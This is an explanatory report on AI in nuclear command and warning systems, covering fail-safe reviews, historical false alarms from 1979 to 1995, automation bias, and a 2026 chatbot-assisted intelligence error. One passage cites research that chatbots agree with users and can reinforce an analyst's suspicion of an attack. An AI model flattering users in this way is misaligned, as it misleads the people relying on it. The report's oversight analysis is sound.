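A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent study of how well a state has protected its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried out the best-known review in the early 1990s. After Senator Sam Nunn urged a review, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. The committee had to consider both halves of the always/never requirement. It took briefings from experts outside government, used red teams to challenge its work and took account of dissenting views.

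Andreasen, a defence official on the National Security Council in the 1990s, writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024) that the committee authorised more than 50 steps in 1992. The codes on submarines are the best-documented result. Most of the findings remain classified, so outsiders can't judge how many of the other steps the Pentagon took.

No similar review took place for about three decades. Then, in section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered an independent study of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the attack-warning system, partly to prevent cyber problems from leading to unauthorised or inadvertent use. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* explains that the study also sought measures against mistaken use, including use after a false warning, which made it broader than a check on locks and codes.

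The public knows almost nothing about the result. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but gives no findings. It is unclear how closely the reviewers looked at AI, what they recommended, or whether the Pentagon accepted it. They finished about two years before the head of STRATCOM told Congress that AI tools were integral to the command's work, so even a thorough review may have missed tools that officers use now.

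In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that cover AI. It argued that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that experts can test a technology adequately before anyone relies on it, but that AI may undermine all three assumptions. The group added that companies are developing the technology outside direct government control. The people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand the models.

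The group has campaigned for these reviews since 2020, and Nunn is one of its chairs, so its support is unsurprising. Its argument about testing is still strong, but it also creates a problem for the proposal, because reviewers who can't adequately test an AI system can't certify that it is safe. They might still conclude that the system should not be used for a particular task.

### A proposed risk assessment for AI

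*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes more specific tests. The Pentagon and the agency that maintains American warheads would write a common standard for assessing AI in nuclear systems. The standard would be stricter for early-warning and decision-support tools, where an error could directly affect a crisis, than for software that models how warheads age.

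The memo concentrates on three hazards:

- An AI model may confidently present false information, which specialists call confabulation or hallucination. Testers would measure how often this happens under many realistic conditions, using data like those the system would handle in service, even if the data are secret.
- Operators may trust the system too much. Testers would watch people use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
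- An attacker may corrupt the system. Testers would simulate a range of known attacks and observe both the software and its operators.

Testing operators along with the software is the most valuable part of the proposal. A program that is right 99 times in 100 could still be dangerous if the people using it stop checking, and testers would not discover this by measuring the program's accuracy alone. The emphasis on confabulation fits some tools better than others, because confabulation is mainly a problem of generative AI, such as the large language models (LLMs) that write answers in ordinary language. According to the memo, simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. For those, the relevant measures would be how often they report a missile that isn't there and how often they miss a real one.

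Under the proposal, the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM would carry out the assessments. They would have the necessary access and expertise, but STRATCOM would be judging tools it uses itself. Arms Control Today has called for independent audits of AI in nuclear operations, along with regular reports by military officials on the tools they use. An outside audit would reduce this conflict of interest if the auditors had the clearances to see the real systems.

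### What a review could find or miss

In a good review, the members could trace each piece of information that reaches the president and check whether AI had produced or altered it. They could discover that one program processes the data from two supposedly independent sensors. In drills, they could see whether officers ever overrule the software and still know how to work without it. McDonnell and colleagues list the loss of operators' skills among the risks of AI, and this loss could happen slowly enough that officers don't notice.

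Rare failures are much harder to find than common ones. If the software made no mistakes in 3,000 simulated warnings, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate was below one in a thousand. That might still be too high for a system that assesses many events every year. The estimate would also hold only if the simulations resembled real conditions. No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so testers would have to invent the most important cases.

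A review that examines systems one at a time may also miss faults that arise between them. McDonnell and colleagues warn that several AI systems operating together may interact in complex and unpredictable ways. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are crucial but insufficient. He concludes that nuclear operations may be the best case for the precautionary principle, which in practice would mean keeping AI out of a task until there is good evidence that it is safe.

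Reviews also go out of date. Three decades passed between the two American reviews, but an AI tool can change with its next software update. A military would need to repeat the relevant tests after each significant change and record which version it had approved.

Finally, a country can review only its own systems, though a false alarm in a rival's warning centre could be just as dangerous to it. Fail-safe reviews need no treaty or inspections, so they are easier to start than arms control, but other countries have no way to check the results. Since 2023 NTI and its partner organisations have held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but not Russia.

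## What happened when warning computers failed before?

American and Russian warning systems have falsely indicated a nuclear attack several times, and each time people recognised the error before a leader ordered a launch. The best-documented cases are American alerts in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. None involved AI, but they show what officers did when a machine indicated that a nuclear war had started, a situation no exercise can fully reproduce.

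### November 1979: a test on the live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this warning, unlike earlier false ones, had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. It looked realistic because it was a test scenario simulating such a strike.

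It is not certain how the scenario reached the live screens. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many later accounts repeat this. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the data somehow crossed onto the regular warning display. NORAD's commander did not know whether to blame a person, the computer or both, and NORAD later acknowledged that it could not reproduce the exact failure.

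Officers found the error by checking the sensors directly. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president, and judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment eight minutes after the first false data. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

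Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. But Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes missile crews on their highest alert and bombers preparing for take-off. Brown had better access to the facts but also wanted to reassure the president. Both versions could be partly true if crews received a warning that did not count as a formal change of alert.

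Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both errors: a new radar's software mistook a simulated target for a real one, and an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Staff caught both at once because they knew tests were under way. Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

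### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In mid-1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that NORAD had no way to see what it was sending.

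The first false numbers, on 28 May, lasted only seconds, and nobody convened a conference. The fault returned on 3 June. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, pieced together the night's events from declassified documents for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The sources conflict on some details, but the main steps, in Washington time, were roughly these:

- **02:25** SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
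- **02:27** SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines.
- **02:28** NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but stayed on board.
- **02:31** SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **02:37** The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and two minutes later the duty officer called a first-level conference.
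- **02:49** The duty officer raised this to a threat assessment conference, although NORAD had already judged the data false.
- **02:51** The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
- **02:57** The conference ended, and SAC ended its own alert a minute later.

Officers realised within minutes that the warning was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they could tell because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. It still took them half an hour to stand down. Hart and Goldwater say the second conference was held to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation much too generous. He asks why officers who had direct sensor data gave so much weight to a screen of random numbers, and concludes that they too readily followed the checklist instead of using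 their judgement.

Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings reappeared. SAC started its engines again, even though the system was by then known to be producing errors, and took 17 minutes to end its alert. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages and added a screen showing what it sent out. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

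One of these alarms may have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive (2012) dated this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since the November alarm came in the morning rather than at night, and the June screens showed numbers much closer to 2,200.

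### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five missiles launched from the United States. The system had been operating for only about a year. Forden explains that American satellites look down at the whole Earth, but Soviet designers pointed theirs at its edge, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. This also reduced the chance that light reflected from clouds or snow would cause a false alarm. That night the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that an unusual amount of sunlight bounced off high clouds towards the satellite.

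The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the warning, and checks showed the satellite working properly. He had learned in training to expect a massive first strike. He later said, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The Union of Concerned Scientists says he relied partly on instinct and reported a false alarm before he knew it was one.

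It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in one place that an officer following procedure would have recommended a launch, and in another only that he would have reported an attack. The difference matters because senior commanders would still have had to believe a report and act on it. Forden suggests that they might not have wanted to start a war based on data from a new and unusual system, but he also thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the satellite had reported hundreds of missiles. Much of the story comes from Petrov's own interviews. He certainly stopped a serious error early, but the claim that he alone saved the world assumes that everyone above him would have failed to catch it.

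The timing was bad. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, said his agency's main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. An American intelligence board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

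### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles on a path away from Russia. It looked to Russian radar crews like an American submarine-launched missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the right people.

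This alarm went further up the chain of command than the other three. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects him to his military advisers, for the first time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their study of inadvertent nuclear war, compare this to the top-level American conference, which is not known to have ever met. Their best guess, in their model, is that Russian leaders would have effectively no time to make an informed decision about a submarine-launched missile.

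The alarm reached President Yeltsin, but that did not necessarily bring Russia close to a launch. Forden writes that the country was briefly poised to attack, but he is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no wider assault, because Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches. If so, Yeltsin was considering one ambiguous rocket, with good evidence that no others were following it. Forden estimates that each of the four alarms probably lasted less than ten minutes, but the June 1980 alarm lasted longer, and the others may have too.

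### What caught the errors

| Alarm | Source of the error | Highest level known | Main evidence that it was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's computers | Threat assessment conference | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| June 1980 | Chip in NORAD's message equipment | Threat assessment conference | Silent sensors and inconsistent numbers |
| September 1983 | Sunlight that a satellite took for missiles | Uncertain, probably well below the leadership | Too few missiles for a first strike |
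| January 1995 | Real rocket that radar crews misread | President | Satellites saw no launches from American missile fields |

Independent sensor data helped end three of the four alarms. In the American cases, the error arose after the sensors had collected their data, so officers could compare the false picture with the original data. Petrov could not make such a comparison in the first few minutes. Soviet radars could have shown that the satellite was wrong, but only after about 15 minutes, based on the timings in Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

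Following procedure helped in 1979 by bringing the right officers together, but in June 1980 it prolonged an alarm that everyone already disbelieved. In 1983, Petrov might have made things worse if he had followed procedure strictly.

Political tension can weaken these checks. According to Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the adversary's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one false sensor reading could be enough to reach that threshold. NORAD also worried about sabotage and was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack.

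On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile about to hit Florida. They were running a simulation of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite unexpectedly came over the horizon and confused them. The radars that should have provided a second view were not operating. NORAD learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

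### Are such accidents inevitable?

The political scientist Scott Sagan used cases like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test two theories of accidents. High-reliability theorists believe good design and management can prevent serious accidents even with very dangerous technology, and cite American aircraft carriers as an example. Normal accident theorists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, expect accidents to be rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before people can stop it. Sagan concluded that the history of American nuclear weapons fits the second theory better.

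Sagan's most important point is that a safeguard is also a new part that can fail. In 1980 NORAD's method of checking its communication lines produced the false warnings. The 1979 alarm came from a test of the warning computers, and the 1983 alarm came from a satellite viewing angle that Soviet designers had chosen partly to avoid false alarms. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire. One fault may disable several safeguards, people may leave the work to others, or they may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of these three effects.

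Extra safeguards can still reduce risk overall. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) find that a backup generally makes failure less likely, but halves the risk only if the two parts fail independently. The backup sensors in 1979 only had to be free of the fault in NORAD's computers to be useful.

American officials took the alarms as evidence that the layers of checking worked. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Hart and Goldwater accepted that there would be more false alerts but denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. Borning, who was much more critical of the military's reliance on computers, agreed that the country had been "nowhere near" launching. An alarm in March 1980 also supports their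 view. One of the missiles in a Soviet test initially seemed as if it might be heading for North America. The military assistant William Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in the Soviet Union.

The American cases support a weaker version of the officials' view, because in peacetime several checks stood between a computer error and a launch, and officers used them. The cases don't justify Brown's certainty about every future alarm, especially if the sensors themselves are wrong or a war seems likely. The record also supports Sagan's claim that fixing one fault does not prevent the next, since GAO found in 1985 that false events had continued after the repairs. But none of these cases shows that a false alarm must eventually cause a war,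 and an accident that is inevitable in theory could still be centuries away.

The two countries could also have reacted to each other's alerts, a danger that neither country's checks could fully control. Soviet forces might have detected American bombers starting their engines and raised their own alert, which the United States might then have noticed. Borning reports that the Pentagon saw no such reaction in June 1980, but that officials would not rule out a future false alarm starting a chain reaction.

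### Judging from a history without nuclear war

The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if each of the four alarms had a one in ten chance of causing a war, which is very high, all four would have ended peacefully about two times in three. If the chance had been one in two, they would all have ended peacefully only about one time in 16. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against a one in two chance than against a one in ten chance.

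Barrett and colleagues had only one case to work from when they estimated how likely a leader is to launch after a false warning reaches them. They began by treating every probability as equally plausible, which gives an average of one in two. Counting the Norwegian rocket as one peaceful outcome lowered the average to one in three for calm periods. They had no comparable case from a crisis, so they left that estimate at one in two. Both estimates mainly reflect the starting assumption, because a single case provides so little evidence.

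The record of past false alarms is also subject to survivorship bias. A large nuclear war might leave few or no people to study the false alarms that came before it. Historians are therefore more likely to exist in worlds where the alarms ended well, so they will tend to find a peaceful record even if luck played a large part.

Other gaps in the record could also mislead. Authors retell the most frightening alarms and pay less attention to the many that officers dismissed in minutes, which can make the system look more dangerous than it was. Secrecy can have the opposite effect by hiding failures. In 1987, Borning could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had ever failed in a similar way, although Petrov's alarm had happened more than three years earlier.

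### What carries over to AI

The machines in these cases followed fixed rules, so their failure rates are a poor guide to AI that learns from data. The way people responded to the machines is more likely to carry over to AI. Podvig asks how officers who gave weight to a screen of random numbers would treat an assessment from a sophisticated AI system, when calling headquarters might not help because nobody there knew how the software had produced it.

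AI could also remove the clues that exposed the earlier errors. In June 1980, the missile counts were absurd and differed between command posts. If one AI system sent every post the same polished assessment, its mistakes might be plausible and consistent. Borning warned in 1987 that data fusion would leave people less time to check the results, and that a computer typically gives no sign when it faces a situation it can't handle.

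In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. The warning system's designers had not considered the moon, so the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. An AI system trained on examples could misidentify something missing from its training data with just as much confidence.

Repairs may be harder with AI. After June 1980, engineers could change the message format and add a check for errors. A learned model may have no single faulty part to replace, and retraining it to fix one mistake could introduce others. But faults in the older computers were also hard to diagnose. NORAD never reproduced the exact failure of 1979, and Brown told Carter in July 1980 that the suspected chip could not be made to fail again in tests.

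AI might have helped with some of these alarms. Software could have compared the satellite's view in 1983 with the position of the sun, or matched the 1995 rocket to Norway's notice of the launch. Ordinary programs could also have done both, if someone had foreseen the problem and the notice had reached the computer.

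## Could a malfunctioning AI mislead the people who decide?

A malfunctioning AI could mislead military commanders, and one apparently did in 2026. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report prepared with a chatbot's help wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces got ready to board it. There is no public report of a comparable AI error in a nuclear warning system. If one occurred, the outcome would depend heavily on whether officers could check the software without relying on it.

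### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the episode on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that the intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring and "immediately set off alarm bells". CNN cited four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

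Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) attributes the boarding preparations to two of CNN's sources, whereas Ynet attributes them to all four. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials took a closer look at the intelligence, for reasons that are not public, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

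CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which oversees operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is the source's opinion, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. The incident was also not a nuclear alert. No sensor had reported a missile, and none of the accounts mentions either country's nuclear forces.

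The incident is still relevant to nuclear decisions because of how the error spread. Once the analyst had put the chatbot's answer into the usual format, it looked like ordinary intelligence work, and officers planned an operation around it. People were involved at every stage, but most of them probably had no reason to suspect that a machine had supplied the most important fact. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information generated by AI.

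An analyst working without AI could have made the same mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. That seems right, but too little is known about what the chatbot told the analyst to say how much its answers contributed to this error.

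### How AI fails in warning and advice

An AI system that detects missile launches learns from examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train it on simulated data, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. Test launches provide real data on what one rising missile looks like, but not on what hundreds would look like at once or what satellites would report while an enemy was attacking them. If testers then rely on similar simulations, a high score may mostly mean that the software's results match its developers' guesses about what an attack would look like.

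AI can also fail in conditions that were missing from its training. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes machine learning as basically statistical. It finds things that tend to occur together, but it doesn't identify what causes them. A system might learn that a certain kind of bright spot usually means a rocket engine, then report a rocket when something else produces a similar spot. Security researchers Michael Depp and Paul Scharre add in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that these systems often lack the sense of context that let Stanislav Petrov doubt a reported attack of only five missiles.

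Lin applies this to the false alarm of November 1979, when simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live screens. He argues that an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic exercise contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside that data to see the mistake. Whether he is right depends on where the simulated data entered the system. The satellites and radars had detected nothing that morning, so software connected directly to them could have exposed the error, as the officers did, but not software that received its data through the faulty computer.

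Language models are also prone to confabulation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. A false sentence about a ship's cargo may not look strange, unlike the absurd missile counts of June 1980.

An officer also can't easily question an AI system's result. Lin explains that people write the instructions of a conventional program, but a trained model stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical values, and a person examining them generally couldn't work out the rules they represent. This difference may matter less during a missile alert, because nobody could trace a conventional program's steps in ten minutes either. In that time, an officer can only look at the original sensor data, if the system shows it.

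The wording of an output can mislead even when the software has detected something real. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that searches images for signs that a missile is being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", it has added a conclusion about the enemy's intentions that the images don't contain, and the analyst may not realise this.

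### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Lin writes that if AI handled everything between the sensors and the final recommendation, a leader would have no other information on which to base a decision. Real leaders would have advisers and other sources, but automation bias could weaken those checks. It can lead people to do nothing because the machine gave no alert, or to act on an alert that is wrong. A warning centre could therefore miss an attack or report one that isn't happening. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position who trusted the software too much would be less likely to suspect a mistake.

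Few experiments on this have involved military people. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

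In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. The cadets did better, changing their answers little more than half as often as the civilians overall and paying more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them.

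Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help people to trust AI about as much as it deserves, though they say they cannot prove this. The cadets may also have changed their answers less partly because they were better at the task, since they had got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. And they were students identifying aircraft for a little course credit, not officers who thought their country might be under attack.

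The experiment may understate the danger from a very reliable system. Half the types of advice participants received were wrong, so they had no long run of correct answers to make them complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A nuclear warning system would have to be extremely accurate for any military to adopt it, and its operators might go years without seeing it fail.

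People also seem to defer to chatbots. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users can give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. If an analyst who suspects an attack asks a chatbot about it, the chatbot might therefore support the suspicion instead of helping to test it.

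The best-known military example is from the 2003 Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre write that humans were in the loop both times, but did not fully understand the complex, highly automated system and were not effectively in control of it. They blame a mixture of human and technical failures, so automation bias is at most part of the explanation. A nuclear alert would also be different, because a false report would pass through many more people before anyone fired. But the shootdowns show that trained crews can kill people on their own side even when a person is required to be involved.

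Depp and Scharre argue that even without automation bias, people can't watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly recognise a fault and take over correctly, though designers often expect them to. They cite the crashes of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 as evidence that designers have to consider how people and automation affect each other. An officer who regularly analyses sensor data would probably be better prepared for a false warning than one who only approves the software's results.

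Lessons from recent wars are harder to draw. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main problem was how much error commanders chose to tolerate, and training operators to be more sceptical would not have solved it.

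The opposite mistake is to distrust a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Officers therefore need some way of knowing when to believe an AI, and telling them to be suspicious of it is not enough.

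### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a system screens 10,000 harmless events a year, such as rocket launches, fires and reflections, and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack. It would raise one false alarm a year on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that the system would always detect it. Over 1,000 years, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real attack. Only about 0.1 per cent of the alarms would be genuine, even though the system correctly classifies 99.99 per cent of harmless events.

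A second sensor with the same error rate could be added, with an alarm counted only when both sensors report an attack. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event once in 100 million events, or once in 10,000 years. About ten real attacks would occur in that time, so ten of every 11 alarms, or about 91 per cent, would be genuine.

Finally, suppose that one AI system processes the data from both sensors, and that this makes the second sensor repeat 10 per cent of the first one's mistakes. There would now be a false alarm every ten years, or 100 for each real attack, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

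The AI might also make each sensor more accurate. The last row of the table is for an AI that cuts each sensor's error rate to a tenth of what it was but leaves the overlap at 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 year | about 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 10,000 years | about 91% |
| Two sensors with a shared AI | 10 years | about 1% |
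| Two sensors, each ten times as accurate, with a shared AI | 100 years | about 9% |

With these numbers, the improved sensors would raise a hundred times as many false alarms as the two older, independent ones. They would raise fewer only if the second sensor repeated fewer than one in 1,000 of the first one's errors. It would be very hard to show by testing that two systems share so few errors, especially in simulations.

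The share of genuine alarms also depends on how likely an attack is. If the yearly chance were one in 100, perhaps because of a long crisis, about 9 per cent of alarms from the original sensors with a shared AI would be genuine, instead of 1 per cent. Officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously than in calm times, but most alarms would still be false.

The example is simpler than reality. Officers see more than a yes or a no, and can consider how many missiles the system reports and whether anyone has a reason to attack. Real sensors also sometimes miss attacks, so requiring two to agree makes a real attack more likely to go unreported.

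But the example does show how automation bias could make a rare error worse. An officer who worked with the single sensor would see a false alarm every year and learn to doubt the sensor. With the shared AI, the same officer might spend an entire posting without seeing a false alarm. When an alarm came, it would be false 99 times out of 100, but nothing in the officer's experience would suggest this.

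### The case for AI in warning

By the same arithmetic, AI would make false alarms rarer if it reduced errors without creating new ones that the sensors share. In the example, two independent sensors, each ten times as accurate, would produce a false alarm only once in a million years. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, notes that more accurate warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A leader who trusted the system to detect a real attack might also feel less pressure to act on a doubtful signal.

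Lin, who takes the risks seriously, thinks most writing on AI and nuclear weapons is too negative. He suggests that AI could help staff resolve conflicting signals more quickly. Messmer argues that if AI gave leaders more time to decide, it could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. AI can't make a missile appear on a ground radar any earlier, so the extra time would have to come from faster analysis. A few more minutes would still help a president who might have only six to decide, as long as the military didn't use the time saved to respond sooner instead.

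AI could also strengthen human control in less urgent work. Lin suggests that it could sort through information about the people who handle nuclear weapons, such as their conduct and finances, and flag concerns for a person to review. Lin also suggests that it could help confirm someone's identity at a secure site from the way they walk. A mistake might be unfair to an employee or delay someone at a door, but there would be time to correct it.

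Horowitz argues more broadly that people exaggerate the danger, often by assuming that militaries will behave foolishly. Militaries want their systems to work, and a warning system with serious safety flaws does not work. They test equipment strictly, and the difficulty of fully testing AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also want to keep control over escalation, so they have little reason to automate warning completely. Knowing the risks could make them more cautious about where they use AI.

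There is some evidence of this caution. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on uses such as cybersecurity for NC3. The department is concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and has used it for the first two in the war with Iran.

This is reassuring about missile warning but much less so about the other information that leaders receive, because Horowitz's argument applies best to large systems that a military formally tests and approves. In the ship incident, an analyst used a chatbot for ordinary work, and the result nearly led to an operation against a nuclear power. A government that is very careful about its warning satellites could still receive a false intelligence report during a crisis.

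### When AI would help and when it would harm

Lin and Depp and Scharre do not reject AI in nuclear operations, and they do not trust it unconditionally either. They disagree with the strongest critics mainly about whether militaries can choose the right uses and keep people properly involved. Lin offers six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies are developing something similar, so there is experience to draw on.
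- People have enough time to review the output.
- There is a clear way to tell whether the output was right.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

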